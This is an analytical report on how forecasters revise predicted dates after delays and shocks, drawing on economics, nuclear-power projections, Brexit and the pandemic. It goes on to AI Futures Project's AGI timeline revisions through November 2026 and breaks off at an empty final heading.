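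None of these shapes fits every case. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) point out that we'd expect a man of 75 to live several more years but wouldn't expect a person of 96 to live much longer, and that films' total earnings follow a power law. Some institutional waits resemble the human lifespan. If the law requires a twelve-month consultation, an agency that has finished ten months of it has about two to go. An open-ended effort to connect new software to several old databases looks more like the power law.

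### Which way the next revision will go

If a forecaster knows that tomorrow's evidence will lower her estimate, she should lower it today. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general rule that her current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each is.

The July launch is an example of this rule. The day before, the forecaster puts the probability of readiness at 70%. She sees a 72% chance of a miss, which would lower her estimate to 58%, and a 28% chance of a launch, which would raise it to 100%. The weighted average of these two outcomes is 70%, so she can't expect her estimate to rise or fall on average.

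In this case she can still predict the direction of her next revision, because only the average revision has to be zero. A fall is much more likely than a rise, but the possible rise is bigger. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, makes this point against the common view that a good forecast should move up and down like a fair coin-tossing game. In his example, a forecaster who thinks Emmanuel Macron has a 60% chance of re-election might expect the next piece of news to move her to 63% if it is good for Macron and to 54% if it is bad. For her average revision to be zero, good news has to be twice as likely as bad.

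So a forecast may drift steadily in one direction without any mistake by the forecaster. The clearest case is a question with a deadline. Suppose that at the start of 2029 she gives a 60% chance that some agency will rely on the claims software by the end of 2032, and that she assumes a constant completion rate. If nothing happens and she learns nothing else, her forecast should be 50% after one year, 37% after two and 20% after three. These figures follow a formula in *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction curves* (2022), in which the chance that the event will not happen is the original chance of failure (here 40%) raised to the power of the fraction of time remaining. A forecaster who still says 60% at the start of 2032 has in effect raised her estimate of the completion rate every year without evidence. Forecasts of what will happen on a fixed day, such as who will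 win an election, do not have this drift.

Forecast launch dates also move back as a delay continues. With a constant rate and an average lag of three years, a forecaster at the start of 2029 expects the launch around the start of 2032. If 2029 passes without a launch, she should move that date to around the start of 2033. This revision is consistent with her original forecast, even though to an outsider she seems to keep postponing a failed prediction. At the start of 2029, she saw a 28% chance of a launch within the year, about two and a half years earlier than expected, which balanced the 72% chance of a one-year postponement. With the Pareto lag and its exponent of 2, the expected date moves back by two years for every year of waiting.

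As a wait goes on, the overall chance of an event can fall while its chance of happening soon rises. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) illustrates this with tourists at a bus stop at 11:30 p.m. They know that 60% of routes still run this late and that, if theirs does, a bus will come before midnight, with an equal chance in each five-minute interval.

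| Time, with no bus so far | Chance of a bus before midnight | Chance of a bus in the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | 60% | 10% |
| 11:35 | 56% | 11% |
| 11:45 | 43% | 14% |
| 11:55 | 20% | 20% |

Of the 61 students who answered problems of this type, none got the numbers right, and only 12 got both directions right. An official waiting for a launch before a grant expires is in the same position as the tourists. She may reasonably become more doubtful that the launch will happen while taking more care to keep next week free.

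Since drift alone isn't a sign of bias, a critic needs a better test. Lewis recommends checking calibration over many questions, that is, whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Another check is how much a forecaster changes her mind in total. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove that if a rational forecaster starts at probability *p* and eventually learns the answer, the squares of all her revisions must add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*). From 70% that is 0.21. Large totals are therefore rare. Someone who starts at 50% and then swings between 30% and 70% seventeen times has moved more than a rational forecaster would in 95% of cases. (Real forecasters of world events moved about 20% too much, by the same measure.)

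A forecaster's confidence also limits how often she should expect to be badly surprised. In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Carlsmith noted that someone who gives an event a 1% chance should think it less than 10% likely that she will ever give it 10%. By the same reasoning, a minister who gives a ten-year delay a 5% chance should think it at most 10% likely that she will ever give it 50%. If ministers who start at 5% reach 50% on half their projects, their original 5% was too low.

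### When the probabilities are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows the inputs. A truly new technology has never been launched before, so there is no record from which to calculate how often an agency would be late if the technology worked. The 60% is a guess, and Bayes' rule only turns it into another guess that looks more precise. Some philosophers go further and doubt that there is any principled way to divide the blame for a failed prediction among the assumptions behind it. Strevens argued in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that the standard Bayesian answer assumes what these critics deny, but he offered another Bayesian answer that he thought avoided the problem.

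A forecaster whose numbers are guesses can still learn which delays matter by using ranges. Suppose she can say only that one agency is late with 10% to 40% of ready technology, and another with 80% to 95%. She is also unsure what probability of readiness to start from.

| Chance of readiness before the miss | After a miss by the prompt agency | After a miss by the slow agency |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9–29% | 44–49% |
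| 70% | 19–48% | 65–69% |
| 90% | 47–78% | 88–90% |

Whichever numbers the forecaster picks, a delay at the prompt agency lowers the estimated probability of readiness by at least 12 points, while a delay at the slow agency lowers it by at most 6. She can investigate the prompt agency's delay and ignore the slow agency's as evidence about the technology.

This doesn't work in every case. If she knows only that the agency is late with somewhere between 20% and 90% of ready technology, a starting belief of 70% could fall to anywhere from 32% to 68%, and she should admit that she doesn't know what the miss means. But the range is easier to narrow than the objection suggests, because it describes the agency more than the technology. She can check how often the agency was late with its last ten pieces of ordinary software, which other organisations were already using without trouble. That rate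 will probably understate how often the agency is late with new technology, which may also need new rules and approvals. Raising the rate to correct for this makes a miss weaker evidence against the technology.

She should also examine the other input. The calculations were based on the assumption that unready software always misses its date, but an agency under political pressure may launch it anyway. Suppose the agency would launch unready software on time half the time, and would be late with ready software only 20% of the time. A miss then lowers her probability that the software is ready from 70% to 48%, instead of to 32% under the original assumption. A launch raises it only to 79%, instead of to 100%.

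## How forecasters revised after political shocks outside AI

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to move a date after a delay. Little is known about whether they move it that far when a government misses a deadline. There seems to be no study that follows outside forecasters through a series of government delays and checks their revised dates against what happened. The nearest evidence comes from economists, who have decades of growth and inflation forecasts to test, and from psychologists who run forecasting tournaments.

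Two Australian states, Queensland and Victoria, run public dashboards of their IT projects, and *Publishing information on project progress* describes the monthly snapshots that James Smith has collected. The article suggests why the delivery dates are a poor guide to what anyone believed. Project managers have a reason to keep quiet about a slip for as long as possible, because a later gain may cancel it out, but to announce a change at once if the client caused it. So if a published date stays the same for ten months and then slips by a year, the manager may have expected a delay from the start.

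US auditors found a more basic problem in the schedule for an Air Force accounting system. According to GAO's *Statusing Progress*, the schedule had no status date to separate what had already happened from what was still a forecast, and the government office in charge did not expect one.

### Whether one revision predicts the next

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested forecasters who predicted the same event several times, such as the oil price in a given year. If a forecaster uses everything she knows each time, her last revision should not help anyone predict her next one. If her cuts of 4 points are usually followed by further cuts of 2, she could have learned this from her record and cut by 6 straight away.

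Nordhaus tested how revisions to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices related to earlier revisions. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones, apparently because forecasters took in news gradually.

This test is valid for delays only if it includes the revisions forecasters make when a project launches. Even a rational forecaster postpones the expected launch date during a wait, and these postponements will look like sluggishness if the test omits the early launches that balance them.

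The test is also weak when there are only a few revisions, as there are after a single political shock such as Brexit, so one case can only illustrate a pattern. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, showed that pooling revisions across several events makes the test more powerful.

### Slow averages and jumpy individuals

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared each revision with the error that remained after it. They fitted the equation

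outcome − new forecast = c + β × (new forecast − old forecast)

If β is zero, the revision does not predict the error. If β is positive, outcomes tend to go further than the revised forecast in the direction of the revision, so forecasters revised too little. If β is negative, they revised too much.

β was 1.23 for the average inflation forecast of US professional forecasters from 1969 to 2010. When the average forecast rose by 1 point, inflation tended to be 1.23 points above the new forecast, so the forecasters had made about 45% of the necessary revision (1 ÷ 2.23).

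This can happen even if every forecaster is rational, as long as some are out of date. Suppose all forecasters expect 2% inflation when news arrives that justifies 4%. In the first quarter, 45% of them notice and move to 4%, while 55% don't. The average rises by 0.9 points to 2.9%, so the remaining gap of 1.1 points is about 1.2 times the revision. In general, if a share λ of forecasters doesn't update in a given quarter, β equals λ ÷ (1 − λ). The measured β implies that forecasters updated every six to seven months on average. Alternatively, everyone may update every quarter but give uncertain new information less than half of the weight. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* found that average forecast errors take six months to a year to halve after an economic shock.

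Concern for reputation could produce the same numbers. A forecaster who sells advice may know that her forecast should fall by 2 points but cut it by only 1, because clients dislike frequent revisions. Coibion and Gorodnichenko showed that this behaviour leads to the same equation. However, they found similar sluggishness in the expectations of consumers, who have no clients to reassure, and in expectations inferred from financial markets.

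Professional forecasts showed little of their usual sluggishness after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The sluggishness also shrank a few quarters into a recession. Forecasters may therefore react slowly to an obscure procurement delay but quickly to a referendum or a ban, because nobody in their profession could miss it.

In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues ran the test on both individual forecasts and their average, using 22 series of US forecasts that included growth, unemployment and interest rates. The average forecast moved too little in 17 series, but individual forecasters moved too far in 14. For real growth in the larger survey, β was 0.44 for the average and −0.15 for individuals.

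These seemingly contradictory results can both be true if forecasters have different information. Suppose a new trade policy will reduce growth by 2 points, and each analyst has her own incomplete evidence about its effect. Some of the evidence points to a fall of 4 points and some to no fall. Because each analyst's evidence is unreliable, she should move her forecast only a third of the way towards what it suggests. Instead she moves it half of the way, which is 50% too far.

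Across a large group of analysts, though, the errors in their evidence cancel out. Anyone who could see all of it would know that growth will fall by about 2 points and revise by nearly that much. The average analyst revises by only 1 point, because each moves halfway toward what their own evidence suggests and ignores what the others have seen.

| | Justified move | Actual move | β |
|---|---|---|---|
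| One analyst, given her own evidence | one third of the way | half of the way | −0.33 |
| The average, given everyone's evidence | nearly all of the way | half of the way | about 1 |

A dramatic revision by one analyst has probably gone too far, while the same revision in the average of forty analysts' forecasts has probably not gone far enough, so a planner should treat the two differently. The gain from correcting for this can be modest. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite an estimate that adjusting average forecasts for their latest revision would have reduced the mean squared error by about 5% between 2007 and 2009.

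The finding about individuals is less secure than the finding about averages. Bordalo and colleagues found that individuals underreacted when forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates. Fuhrer studied the same survey of US professionals, a European survey of professionals, and a US survey of consumers, and concluded that individuals significantly underreact to new information.

Doubt about a source can also make people revise their beliefs less. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, models people who suspect that their information may be worthless. In the model, this suspicion makes them underreact to surprises in every setting, while no kind of distrust makes them overreact in every setting. A forecaster who has heard several ministers announce launch dates might well respond weakly to the next announcement, and that response might be justified.

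### Small, frequent revisions in tournaments

Economic surveys collect forecasts monthly or quarterly, but Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied people who could revise whenever they liked. They scored 515 forecasters in a US government tournament between 2011 and 2015 on 481 questions about world events. The score measures the squared error of each probability, from 0 for perfect foresight to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions gives 0.5.

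The researchers divided forecasters by how often and how far they revised, then scored them on a separate set of questions.

| Average error score (lower is better) | Small revisions | Large revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.292 | 0.374 |
| Infrequent | 0.394 | 0.432 |

About two thirds of forecasters would have scored better if they had revised further when news arrived. The researchers tested this by recalculating everyone's last forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions increased errors by up to 4%, while revisions 20 to 30% larger reduced them by 0.3%. Forecasters who made small revisions did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. Frequent revisers started no better than anyone else but became more accurate over time.

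The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to about an hour of training, which taught them, among other things, to start with how often similar events had happened. The trained forecasters made revisions 12% smaller than the others did and were more accurate.

Half of the questions were open for less than three months, and news about them usually arrived gradually. Atanasov and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold when a single announcement resolves much of the uncertainty, as in a drug trial. They doubt that sudden political change would overturn it, because the tournament covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. Even so, a forecaster who has just learned the result of a referendum may need to make one large revision.

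### Nuclear power after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Building reactors remained technically feasible, but several governments became less willing to allow it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, publishes low and high projections of world nuclear capacity every year, so its revisions are on record.

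In its first projections after the Fukushima accident, IAEA (2011) cut its low projection for nuclear capacity in 2030 by 8% and its high projection by 7%. Two years earlier, it had raised both by 8%. By September 2013, the IAEA had cut each projection by about another 20 gigawatts (GW), according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA foresees continued growth in nuclear capacity* (2013). The table shows the projections for 2030. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported changes.

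| Year of projection | Low, GW | High, GW |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 510 | 810 |
| 2010 | about 545 | about 800 |
| 2011 | 501 | 746 |
| 2012 | about 455 | about 740 |
| 2013 | 435 | 722 |

The low projection fell by about as much in the second year after the accident as in the first, then fell again. Nordhaus's test is designed to detect this kind of sequence. IAEA (2013) described growth over the period as slowed but not reversed.

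Nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 2011, when the IAEA counted 375 GW. *报告：全球核电装机容量到2060年可能增长两倍* (Liu and Meng, 2026), a Xinhua article, gives the agency's figure for the end of 2025 as 377.1 GW. Linear growth from the 2012 level to the low 2013 projection for 2030 would have brought capacity to about 418 GW by then. Part of the shortfall arises because the recent totals exclude idle reactors, which World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections* put at 19.7 GW at the end of 2024. Adding them back still leaves capacity about 20 GW short. The final result won't be known until 2030, but even the lowest of these projections now looks too high.

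The IAEA's projections had been too high for decades before Fukushima. WISE's *IAEA slower nuclear growth after Fukushima*, from a group that campaigns against nuclear power, cites a 1975 forecast of 1,600 GW by 1990, when the actual figure was 325 GW. The cuts after Fukushima may have corrected this old optimism as well as responding to the accident, so they don't show that the agency reacted too slowly. The IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power Estimates for the Period up to 2050* (2011) also states that its figures were "not intended to be predictive". Its low projection assumed few policy changes beyond those already planned, which makes it closer to a conditional forecast than to an all-things-considered one.

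New political constraints probably don't explain the agency's whole revision. Its head of planning named Germany, Switzerland and Japan as the countries where nuclear power had become contested, but the high projection for 2030 fell almost as much in North America (10%) as in Western Europe (11%). It fell by 4% in the Far East, where China's growth probably outweighed Japan's troubles. The agency had other reasons for caution in 2011, including the lingering financial crisis and the lack of a new climate treaty.

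The IAEA's projections for nuclear power began to rise again a decade after the Fukushima accident. World Nuclear News' *Doubling of nuclear capacity by 2050 requires 'concerted action', says IAEA* (2021) reported the first upward revision since the accident, and Liu and Meng describe the 2026 revision as the sixth rise in a row. The International Energy Agency, a separate body, raised its own nuclear forecast in November 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026), it expects the disruption from war in the Middle East to strengthen the return to nuclear power. Fukushima made governments more worried about safety and the war made them more worried about imported fuel, but neither event changed whether engineers can build a reactor.

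### Growth forecasts after Brexit and the 2025 tariffs

Britain voted to leave the European Union on 23 June 2016. The Bank of England's May forecast had assumed continued membership, so the vote invalidated that assumption as well as providing new information. The Bank's next forecast, in August, cut predicted growth for 2017 from 2.3% to 0.8%.

| | Growth in 2017 | Growth in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
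| Forecast, May 2016 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Forecast, August 2016 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Forecast, November 2016 | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Forecast, February 2017 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| First official estimate of the outcome | 1.8% | 1.4% |

The Bank appears to have clearly overreacted in its growth forecast for 2017, which it lowered by 1.5 points and then raised by 1.2 within six months. The August forecast already allowed for the Bank's emergency interest-rate cut, so that cut alone can't explain why growth was better than expected.

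The Bank's August cut to its 2018 growth forecast was too small. The Bank seems to have been partly right that growth would slow but wrong about when, because households kept spending in the months after the vote. It cut its growth forecast for 2017 and 2018 combined from 4.6% to 2.6%, and the first official estimates put growth at 3.2%. On those figures, 1.4 percentage points of the 2-point cut were justified. Statisticians later raised their estimate for 2017, which makes the August forecast look even more pessimistic.

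A forecast can also rebound because the policy changes. After President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025, the International Monetary Fund cut its forecast of world growth in 2025 from 3.3% to 2.8%. It raised the forecast to 3.0% in July and 3.2% in October. Trump had paused many of the tariffs a week after announcing them, and the United States and China agreed in May to reduce theirs. Some of the April cut was a reasonable response to tariffs that never fully took effect. The referendum result in Britain stood, so the Bank's rebound is better evidence of how well it forecast than the IMF's is.

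### Vaccine dates during the pandemic

Even after emergency funding had begun, specialists expected COVID-19 vaccines to reach the public later than they did. In June 2020, a month after Operation Warp Speed launched, researchers at McGill University asked 28 vaccine specialists when the general public in the United States or Canada would be able to get a vaccine. Their median best guess was September or October 2021, and their median estimate of the earliest possible date was June 2021.

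Every American adult became eligible for a COVID-19 vaccine on 19 April 2021. The specialists had revised their forecasts most of the way from the usual ten years or longer to the true date, but they were still about five months too late. Eligibility came even before the date that the typical specialist thought was the soonest possible.

The 28 answers are weaker evidence of underreaction than 28 forecasts of different events would be. All of the specialists were forecasting the same event, so they would all look too cautious if the first trials went unusually well. Several vaccines did succeed, and we can't tell from the date alone how much of the error came from underestimating emergency funding and how much from good luck in the laboratory. The case does show the danger of relying on historical development times after governments have changed what determines them, since anyone who had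 kept to the ten-year figure would have been wrong by about nine years.

### Why forecasters change their minds

Forecasters can make the same revision for different reasons. After a government bans a technology for three years, one forecaster may move her deployment date back three years to account for the ban. Another may make the same change because she decides that the politicians are more hostile to technology than she thought. A third may be following her colleagues or overreacting to a week of alarming headlines.

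If forecasters revised because of a new legal constraint, the revisions should be largest in the places and years where it applies. The regional nuclear projections allow a rough check, and new constraints alone don't seem to explain the revisions there. If forecasters revised because their view of policymakers changed, their forecasts of other decisions by the same government should change too. The Brexit, tariff and vaccine figures can't show whether this happened, because they cover only growth or the date of one product.

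It is hard to tell whether forecasters are copying each other or reacting to the same news. Bordalo and colleagues mention evidence from Fuhrer that forecasters who have moved away from the average tend to return to it, which is consistent with copying. But Bordalo and colleagues also found that forecasters seldom all revise in the same direction. For real growth, fewer than 80% of forecasters revised in the same direction in about 75% of the quarters in the larger survey.

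Vivid news should produce a large revision followed by a reversal. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) provides some experimental support. It measured how strongly people reacted to informative signals, with 1 as the rational level. Among people whose answers fitted one model of belief updating, the reaction was about 2.1 when the task involved abstract urns and 3.3 when it came with a story. Among those who fitted a second model, the story made no difference. The Bank of England's forecasts for 2017 show a large revision and then a reversal, but a forecaster who was not swayed by vivid news and simply misjudged when the slowdown would begin would have produced the same numbers.

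Published figures alone will rarely show which reason led a forecaster to change her date. GAO's *Update the Program Cost Estimate with Actual Costs* advises estimators to write down the reason for every change, and doing the same for changes to forecast dates would help. Asking the forecaster what her date would be if the government lifted the ban tomorrow would also help. If she goes back to her old date, she was responding to the ban, but if she keeps most of the delay, she has changed her mind about the government or the technology.

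## How AI forecasters revised their dates, 2022 to 2026

Some AI forecasters publish a reason with each new date. The fullest record comes from AI Futures Project, whose members have listed their median forecasts for the arrival of AGI going back to 2018. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland revised their medians from 2022 to November 2025.

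| Revision | Forecaster | AGI median | Stated reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Lifland | 2060 → 2050 | he had underestimated progress on two benchmarks | capability |
| December 2022 | Kokotajlo | 2029 → 2027 | none, but he had just joined OpenAI | unknown |
| January 2024 | Lifland | 2050 → 2038 | probably faster progress, such as GPT-4 | capability |
| Mid-2024 | Lifland | 2038 → 2035 | partly, time spent with people who expected AGI sooner | other people's views |
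| December 2024 | Lifland | 2035 → 2032 | early results from the group's model, and a high benchmark score | model and capability |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 → 2028 | a new forecasting argument from colleagues | model |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2032 → 2031 | results from the group's model | model |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2031 → 2033 | corrections to the model, and signs that AI tools could slow people down | model and capability |
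| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 → end of 2029 | a conversation with another forecaster | other people's views |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | end of 2029 → 2030 | progress slower than in *AI 2027* | capability |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2033 → 2035 | early results from a new model | model |

Neither of them gave a political or institutional reason for any of these changes, though they may still have thought politics mattered. Some members of the group had assumed there would be no slowdowns from non-technical causes, such as new laws, so they couldn't later cite such a cause to explain a delay.

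The categories are also rough. Kokotajlo credited his February 2025 revision to his colleagues' argument, but said he probably found it convincing because of events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. Lifland has forgotten exactly why he made his January 2024 revision, which is the largest in the table at twelve years.

### The model that added up to five years

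In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027*. *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the new model, which forecasts full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one did. Both models rely on the *time horizon*, a measurement by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. The time horizon is the length of the programming tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take to do them.

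With Lifland's central estimates as inputs, the old model gave January 2027 for AI that could take over an AI company's programming if time horizons grew faster than exponentially, and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model gave December 2031. The group broke down the larger of the two gaps, which is about five years:

| Cause of the later date | Approximate years added | Kind of reason |
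|---|---|---|
| Time horizons at 80% success grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 | capability |
| Other changes to estimated inputs | 0.4 | mostly judgement |
| AI speeds up its own development less before it can do all the coding | 2 | model |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 | forecast of inputs |
| Experiments also need computing power | 1 | model |

The two-year item covered two errors in the old model. First, the model left out diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI help doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever, although each improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Second, it overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the years before AI could do all the coding. The group traced half of this second error to a bug.

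So only about 0.6 of the five years came from measured progress, and even that figure excluded a strong result by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% success level. Most of the rest came from considerations that already applied in April 2025 but that the group had not noticed. The closest to an institutional reason was slower growth in computing power and staff. The group listed chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as possible limits on growth, but did not mention any law or government decision.

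The forecasters' own dates moved less than the model's. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model, and his own forecast had been 2030 when the model's was December 2028. His new median was mid-2032, for a slightly easier milestone.

Kokotajlo said at the time that he had private information pointing to an earlier date, and that he expected his next revision, one to three months later, to reflect it. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so he should have revised immediately, unless he also saw a small chance of news that would move his date much later. His next revision moved the date earlier by about a year and a half.

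### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would keep rather than its human programmers. AI Futures Project's reasons were almost all about capability. METR had updated its measurements, new models had continued the fast trend since 2024, and Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

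He had also cut the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete, from three years of a person's work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Getting from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling this change brings the date forward by about six months. The true effect was probably smaller, because the doublings get quicker in the group's model. Up to a third of his revision may therefore reflect a new view of the milestone rather than a faster trend.

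In April, the group cited fast adoption as one reason to expect capability to arrive sooner. It pointed out that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release. In August, the group made revenue one of its three methods for estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive.

The method the group trusted most in August used *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo thought that the uplift was 2, that the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the gain would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which gives May 2028. The full model gave an earlier date, and Kokotajlo's final median was November 2027.

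The present uplift from AI is hard to measure. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the reported uplift rose from a factor of 1.25 to a factor of 4 in seven months, but AI Futures Project suspected that the staff overestimated their gains. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

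Kokotajlo also moved his date one month earlier because of how closely events were matching the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. For uplift, the actual figure was only 17% of what the scenario predicted.

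### METR's estimate and the November revision

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

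The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. When METR included every developer's models, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR settled on "around twice" the old rate and said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

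METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) stressed that METR was confident faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. He also noted that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far it applies to messier work. Outsiders can't fully check METR's judgement. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

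The AI Futures Project estimated from these figures that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. As a rough check, if progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's share is a factor of 1.8 if the causes add, or 1.74 (2 to the power 0.8) if they multiply.

This was a surprise, though not a political shock. Kokotajlo expected faster progress than his colleagues, but using his August model he had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November at less than 4%. He had also given only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human researchers unnecessary, would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now thought this milestone likely in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance of AGI, as they define it, before 2028, and named the METR study as the biggest single influence.

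They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that show a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the trend in AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

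In the first method, the group discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's figure of 1.7. This is a way of applying Bayes' rule, but it treats the figure as a fact, although METR had called it highly uncertain. A forecaster who really believed the August figure of 4% might think METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After reading the study, she should put the chance that it is real at 0.04 × 0.8 ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1), or 25%. That is a big increase, but she would still think the speed-up was probably smaller.

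She could reasonably revise her forecast further if she decided that the 4% had been a mistake, since a result that was very unlikely under a model is also evidence against the model. The group did decide it was a mistake and looked for the cause, but its preliminary analysis found no firm answer. It also noticed that the simulations gave later dates when required to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well, because the acceleration then looked less sudden.

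Others also revised their forecasts after the study. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had no part in the study. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz thought the revisions went in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. He also complained that people should have revised months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal pace.

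Kokotajlo's record partly supports his complaint. Between February 2025 and January 2026 he moved his AGI median later four times, and in 2026 he moved his dates earlier three times. Nordhaus found long runs of revisions in one direction among forecasters who absorb news too slowly. The passage of time alone can't explain the first run, because the median moved more than three years later in about one year. But seven revisions by one person are far too few for a proper test, and his errors in the first run came partly from a model that he and his colleagues then fixed.

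### What the condition leaves out

The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September 2026, between the August and November forecasts, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development within a nine-hour period. This gave anyone with an all-things-considered forecast a reason to move their dates later. The AI Futures Project had no such reason, because its forecasts are conditional, and its November dates were much earlier than its August ones.

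The endorsement was a political event, but it could still have affected a conditional forecast indirectly. Fierce competitors rarely offer to slow down together, so a forecaster might have suspected that the companies had seen something alarming in their own results. That would be a reason to move the date earlier.

The group has good reasons to leave politics out. It wants to influence policy, and Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible. To decide whether to act, people need to know what will happen if nobody does. If the group included the chance of a pause, its dates would move later whenever politicians took the danger more seriously, which would make the danger look more distant. Leaving politics out also makes revisions easier to interpret, because changes in politics don't get mixed up with changes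 in the technology.

But a planner who wants to know when AGI will exist also has to account for political delays. In December 2026 the forecasting group Swift Centre estimated a 19% chance that deliberate slowing, voluntary or compulsory, would delay AGI by a year or more. Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, combined the panel's answers with the AI Futures Project's dates and found that the medians moved seven to nine months later. (TED-AI is the group's term for what this report calls AGI.) He assumed that a slowdown is equally likely whether AGI would otherwise come early or late.

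A 19% chance of delay can move the median by more than half a year. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, without a slowdown, an event has no chance of happening by the end of 2026, a 50% chance by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. She then adds a 19% chance of a delay of exactly one year. Her probability for the end of 2027 falls to 0.81 × 50%, or about 41%. For the end of 2028 it is 0.81 × 60% + 0.19 × 50%, or about 58%. She now reaches 50% in the middle of 2028, about six months later than before, because her probability rises too slowly after 2027 to make up the lost nine points sooner.

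Oscar seems to have come closest of these forecasters to moving a date for political reasons, but he was adding a general risk of slowing and did not name an event that had changed his mind. Mowshowitz discussed a possible pause but did not lengthen his timelines because of it.

### Real-world inertia and the wider panel

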